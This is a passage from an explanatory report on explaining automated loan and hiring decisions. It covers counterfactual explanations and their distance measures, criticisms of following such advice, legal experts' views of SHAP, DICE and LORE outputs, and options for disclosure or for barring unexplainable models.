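Such an error is also easier to find when it is repeated. Nisbett and Wilson found that an item's position affected people's choices by comparing many shoppers, and no single shopper's explanation would have revealed this. The scale of automated decisions is therefore a better reason to test models on many cases than to demand a perfect causal explanation in each letter.

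### Counterfactuals in place of factors

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the best-known proposal for explaining a model without describing how it works, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They argue that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different result in future. Their example is a notice stating that an applicant was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have been offered one if it had been £45,000.

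To find such a statement, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired output y′. It solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises any difference between the model's output f(x′) and the desired output. The second, d, measures how much x′ differs from the applicant's original data. The computer repeats the search with larger values of λ, which give the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to the desired one. Different random starting points can lead to different answers.

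Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much it varies between people. The company calculates it by taking the median distance between people's values and the input's median. Dividing a change by MADₖ makes it count less if the input varies widely. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squared ones, tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs.

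They tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. The network's training data led it to predict lower grades for Black students. The table shows which inputs would have given two students an average prediction under each of three measures of distance.

| Distance | Black student: grade average 3.3, exam 28.0 | White student: grade average 2.7, exam 18.3 |
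|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, original units | 5.3, 28.9 and white | 8.4 and 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4, 33.4 and white | 2.9 and 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 3.3, 33.5 and white | 2.7 and 34.9 |

In the first row, the distance measure counts one point of grade average the same as one exam point, although a point of grade average is a far bigger change for a student. The search therefore recommends grade averages that don't exist, since American averages normally stop at around 4. In the last row, it recommends a plausible exam score for each student and leaves the grade average unchanged. Every row uses the same network and students, so the results differ only because of the distance measure.

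The Black student's explanation reveals that the network used race, which a list of exam results and grades would have hidden. The same network produced the white student's explanation, which doesn't mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a factor's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the factor was irrelevant.

### The scorecard again

The refused applicant on the scorecard from the first section needed 15 more points. A better score on either missed payments or credit history could have supplied all 15, but a better score on income could have added at most 10. Yet income was the main reason when the applicant was compared with the average approved applicant, a method close to one that American regulators accept.

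Both statements are true, but they suit different purposes. The comparison shows the applicant where they fell furthest short of people who got loans. The counterfactual is more useful to someone who suspects a mistake, because correcting an error in the payment record, unlike correcting the income figure, could reverse the refusal on its own. Neither is ideal for someone planning to reapply. The factors that could have reversed the result are also the hardest to change, since a longer credit history takes years to build and nobody can undo a missed payment.

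The scorecard also has no single nearest counterfactual. Suppose three lenders use it but have different customers, so the spread of points for each input differs between lenders. The table shows the results of applying Wachter and colleagues' distance to the same applicant at each lender.

| | MAD, income | MAD, credit history | MAD, missed payments | Smallest change that leads to approval | Distance |
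|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 points for missed payments | 1.5 |
| Lender B | 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 points for credit history | 1.5 |
| Lender C | 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 points for income and 5 for credit history | 2 |

Ties are also possible. If the MAD were 4 for income and 5 for both of the others, the applicant could make up the 15 points from credit history, missed payments or any mixture of the two. Counting only whole points, there are 16 such counterfactuals, all at a distance of 3. The lender would have to choose one, and nothing in the scorecard makes one choice more correct than another.

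*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this trade-off more generally. Necessary reasons give concise explanations but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but there can be very many of them. In the ordinary sense of these words, a better payment record or a longer credit history would each have been sufficient for this applicant, so neither was necessary.

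### Advice that doesn't work

The most thorough criticism of counterfactuals concerns what happens when people follow them. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that people can change inputs only through their actions, and one action may change several inputs at once.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 46. The lender truthfully reports that $4,000 more income would have been enough.

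| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | 3 | 46 | Refusal |
| Takes a better-paid job | $45,000 | 0 | 45 | Refusal |
| Waits a year and gets a small raise | $42,000 | 4 | 50 | Approval |

The applicant who follows the advice most eagerly ends up with a lower score than before, because the letter didn't mention length of employment and they had no reason to protect it.

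Barocas and colleagues also object to measuring distance by how much inputs vary in a lender's data. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant, which depends on things like health and family. A lender that knew more about these could give better advice, but it would have to collect private information to help people make their own choices.

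Other problems come from the model. If it favours people who have been in their job for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five, an applicant who waits too long could overshoot the target. Retraining may also move the target before the applicant reaches it. When the outcome is more than a yes or no, a lender could explain how to get a loan at a high interest rate, which is the most profitable for the lender, and leave out how to get a cheaper one.

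Most seriously, a search for the easiest change can hide the main reason. Developers usually tell the software to ignore things that people can't change, such as race. If race had counted heavily against someone, the letter might recommend more savings and leave them thinking the result had been in their control. Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons are better for justifying a decision, while counterfactuals are better for helping people change the next one. They also warn that both give companies considerable power over what to reveal.

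Some of these problems have practical solutions. A company can offer applicants several counterfactuals or a tool for trying out changes, although enough answers would reveal the model. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter's team has argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the lender has since retrained the model. This would make lenders more careful about what they put in their letters, though they might respond by setting harder targets.

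In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. That suggestion leaves all of these choices to the company or a national court.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in data protection law to judge the kind of explanations that software produces. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine completed questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser after a model that combined many decision trees and was trained on German loan data had refused a customer credit.

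Every expert saw a chart of SHAP scores for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three were a chart of SHAP scores for the refused customer, a table of two counterfactuals from a program called DICE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one for the refusal and one for approval.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The chart for the whole model did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would let a customer contest the decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that the counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The experts were evenly divided on whether the customer's SHAP chart was enough to contest the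 decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking lawfulness.

In the interviews, some experts wanted the bank to explain why its decision was acceptable, as well as how the model reached it. Several recommended plain text alongside the charts, or an explanation in layers that customers could open one at a time. The experts' answers changed little depending on whether the model had correctly classified the customer as high-risk.

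The study cannot establish what lawyers in general think, because only six experts judged the counterfactuals and four judged the rules. Some complaints were about confusing charts, which better design could fix. Better design would not resolve the doubts about lawfulness, because a counterfactual describes what the model would do with different data but does not show whether the model should use that data at all.

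### What a company could truthfully disclose

A company that uses a deep network can still make several kinds of true and useful statements about it. The table gives invented examples for a network that screens job applications.

| Kind of disclosure | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that survive different methods and retraining | "Relevant experience was among the top four factors under both methods we used, and in 24 of 25 retrained copies" | Understanding the decision |
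| Tested sensitivity | "Removing a career gap reversed 15% of 400 past rejections (margin of error 3.5 points)" | Contesting the decision |
| The designers' objective | "We trained the system to predict who would stay for two years" | Judging whether the system is justified |
| Known failures | "The system is less accurate for CVs translated from another language" | Asking for human review |

The company would find the surviving factors by applying at least two attribution methods to the network it uses and repeating the analysis on retrained copies. Earlier tests suggest the list would often be short and, for some applicants, might be empty. If it were empty, the company would have to report that no small group of factors stood out, which is informative but would not satisfy a law that assumes main parameters exist. Even if the copies agreed, the company would still need to test the network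 that made the decision.

Sensitivity tests come closer to the cause because they measure what happens when something changes. The margin of error in the example is 0.035, from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400). For a single candidate, the company can compare repeated runs. In the earlier example, adding management experience cut the rejection rate from 90% to 20%. With 50 runs of each version, the company could measure that 70-point drop to within about 14 points. That is accurate enough to show that management experience mattered a great deal, but not to show whether it mattered more than a factor with a 65-point effect.

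Deleting a career gap may make a CV shorter or leave odd dates behind, so the company should publish how it made the change as well as the result.

The designers' objective can't explain any single rejection, but knowing it lets people challenge the system's purpose. A candidate might argue that predicted length of service has little to do with being good at the job, or that using it disadvantages people who care for relatives. The designers can also defend the objective because they chose it, whereas they can't defend a pattern that emerged in training.

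Known failures are perhaps the most useful disclosure for someone with an unusual record, who can then ask for a person to review the application. But a company that never tests its model on translated CVs will have no failure to report, so a rule that requires companies to disclose failures also needs to require them to look for failures. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large statistical studies to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

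### Barring models that nobody can explain

A regulator might prefer to bar unexplained models from important decisions, as Colorado's August draft would. Unlike a more elaborate notice, a ban puts the burden on the company that chose the model and stops a hidden error before it affects thousands of people. It also reduces accuracy only slightly where an interpretable model predicts about as well.

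Deciding which models count as explained is difficult. One possible standard would require that changing the stated reasons usually reverse a refusal. In the FinRegLab credit tests, changing the four inputs named by the better SHAP tools reversed 13% of the complex models' refusals, and the figure for the readable logistic regression was 9%. A 50% standard would have barred them all. Those tests were demanding, but they show that a readable model with 44 inputs can fail a causal test as badly as a network. A standard based on readability would pass the logistic regression, though its letters would still omit much of what produced each refusal.

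Any decision to bar a model should also consider what would replace it. For loan decisions based on a table of financial data, the replacement can be a scorecard. For CVs or letters, it may be a tired recruiter with two minutes per application, whose stated reasons might be no more accurate than those of the stocking shoppers. A recruiter can listen to an objection and change the decision, but an employer that uses a model can also have a person do this.

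The case for barring networks is strongest when the law specifies the grounds for a decision, as it does for many public benefits and licences. An official must show whether the applicant met the legal conditions, and a network's prediction adds no lawful ground for refusal. The case is weaker for private decisions that have always involved prediction, such as which borrower will repay. For these, a regulator could allow a network only if it clearly outperforms the best interpretable model, and could require the company to publish its sensitivity tests and, for a fixed period, honour any counterfactual it gives.
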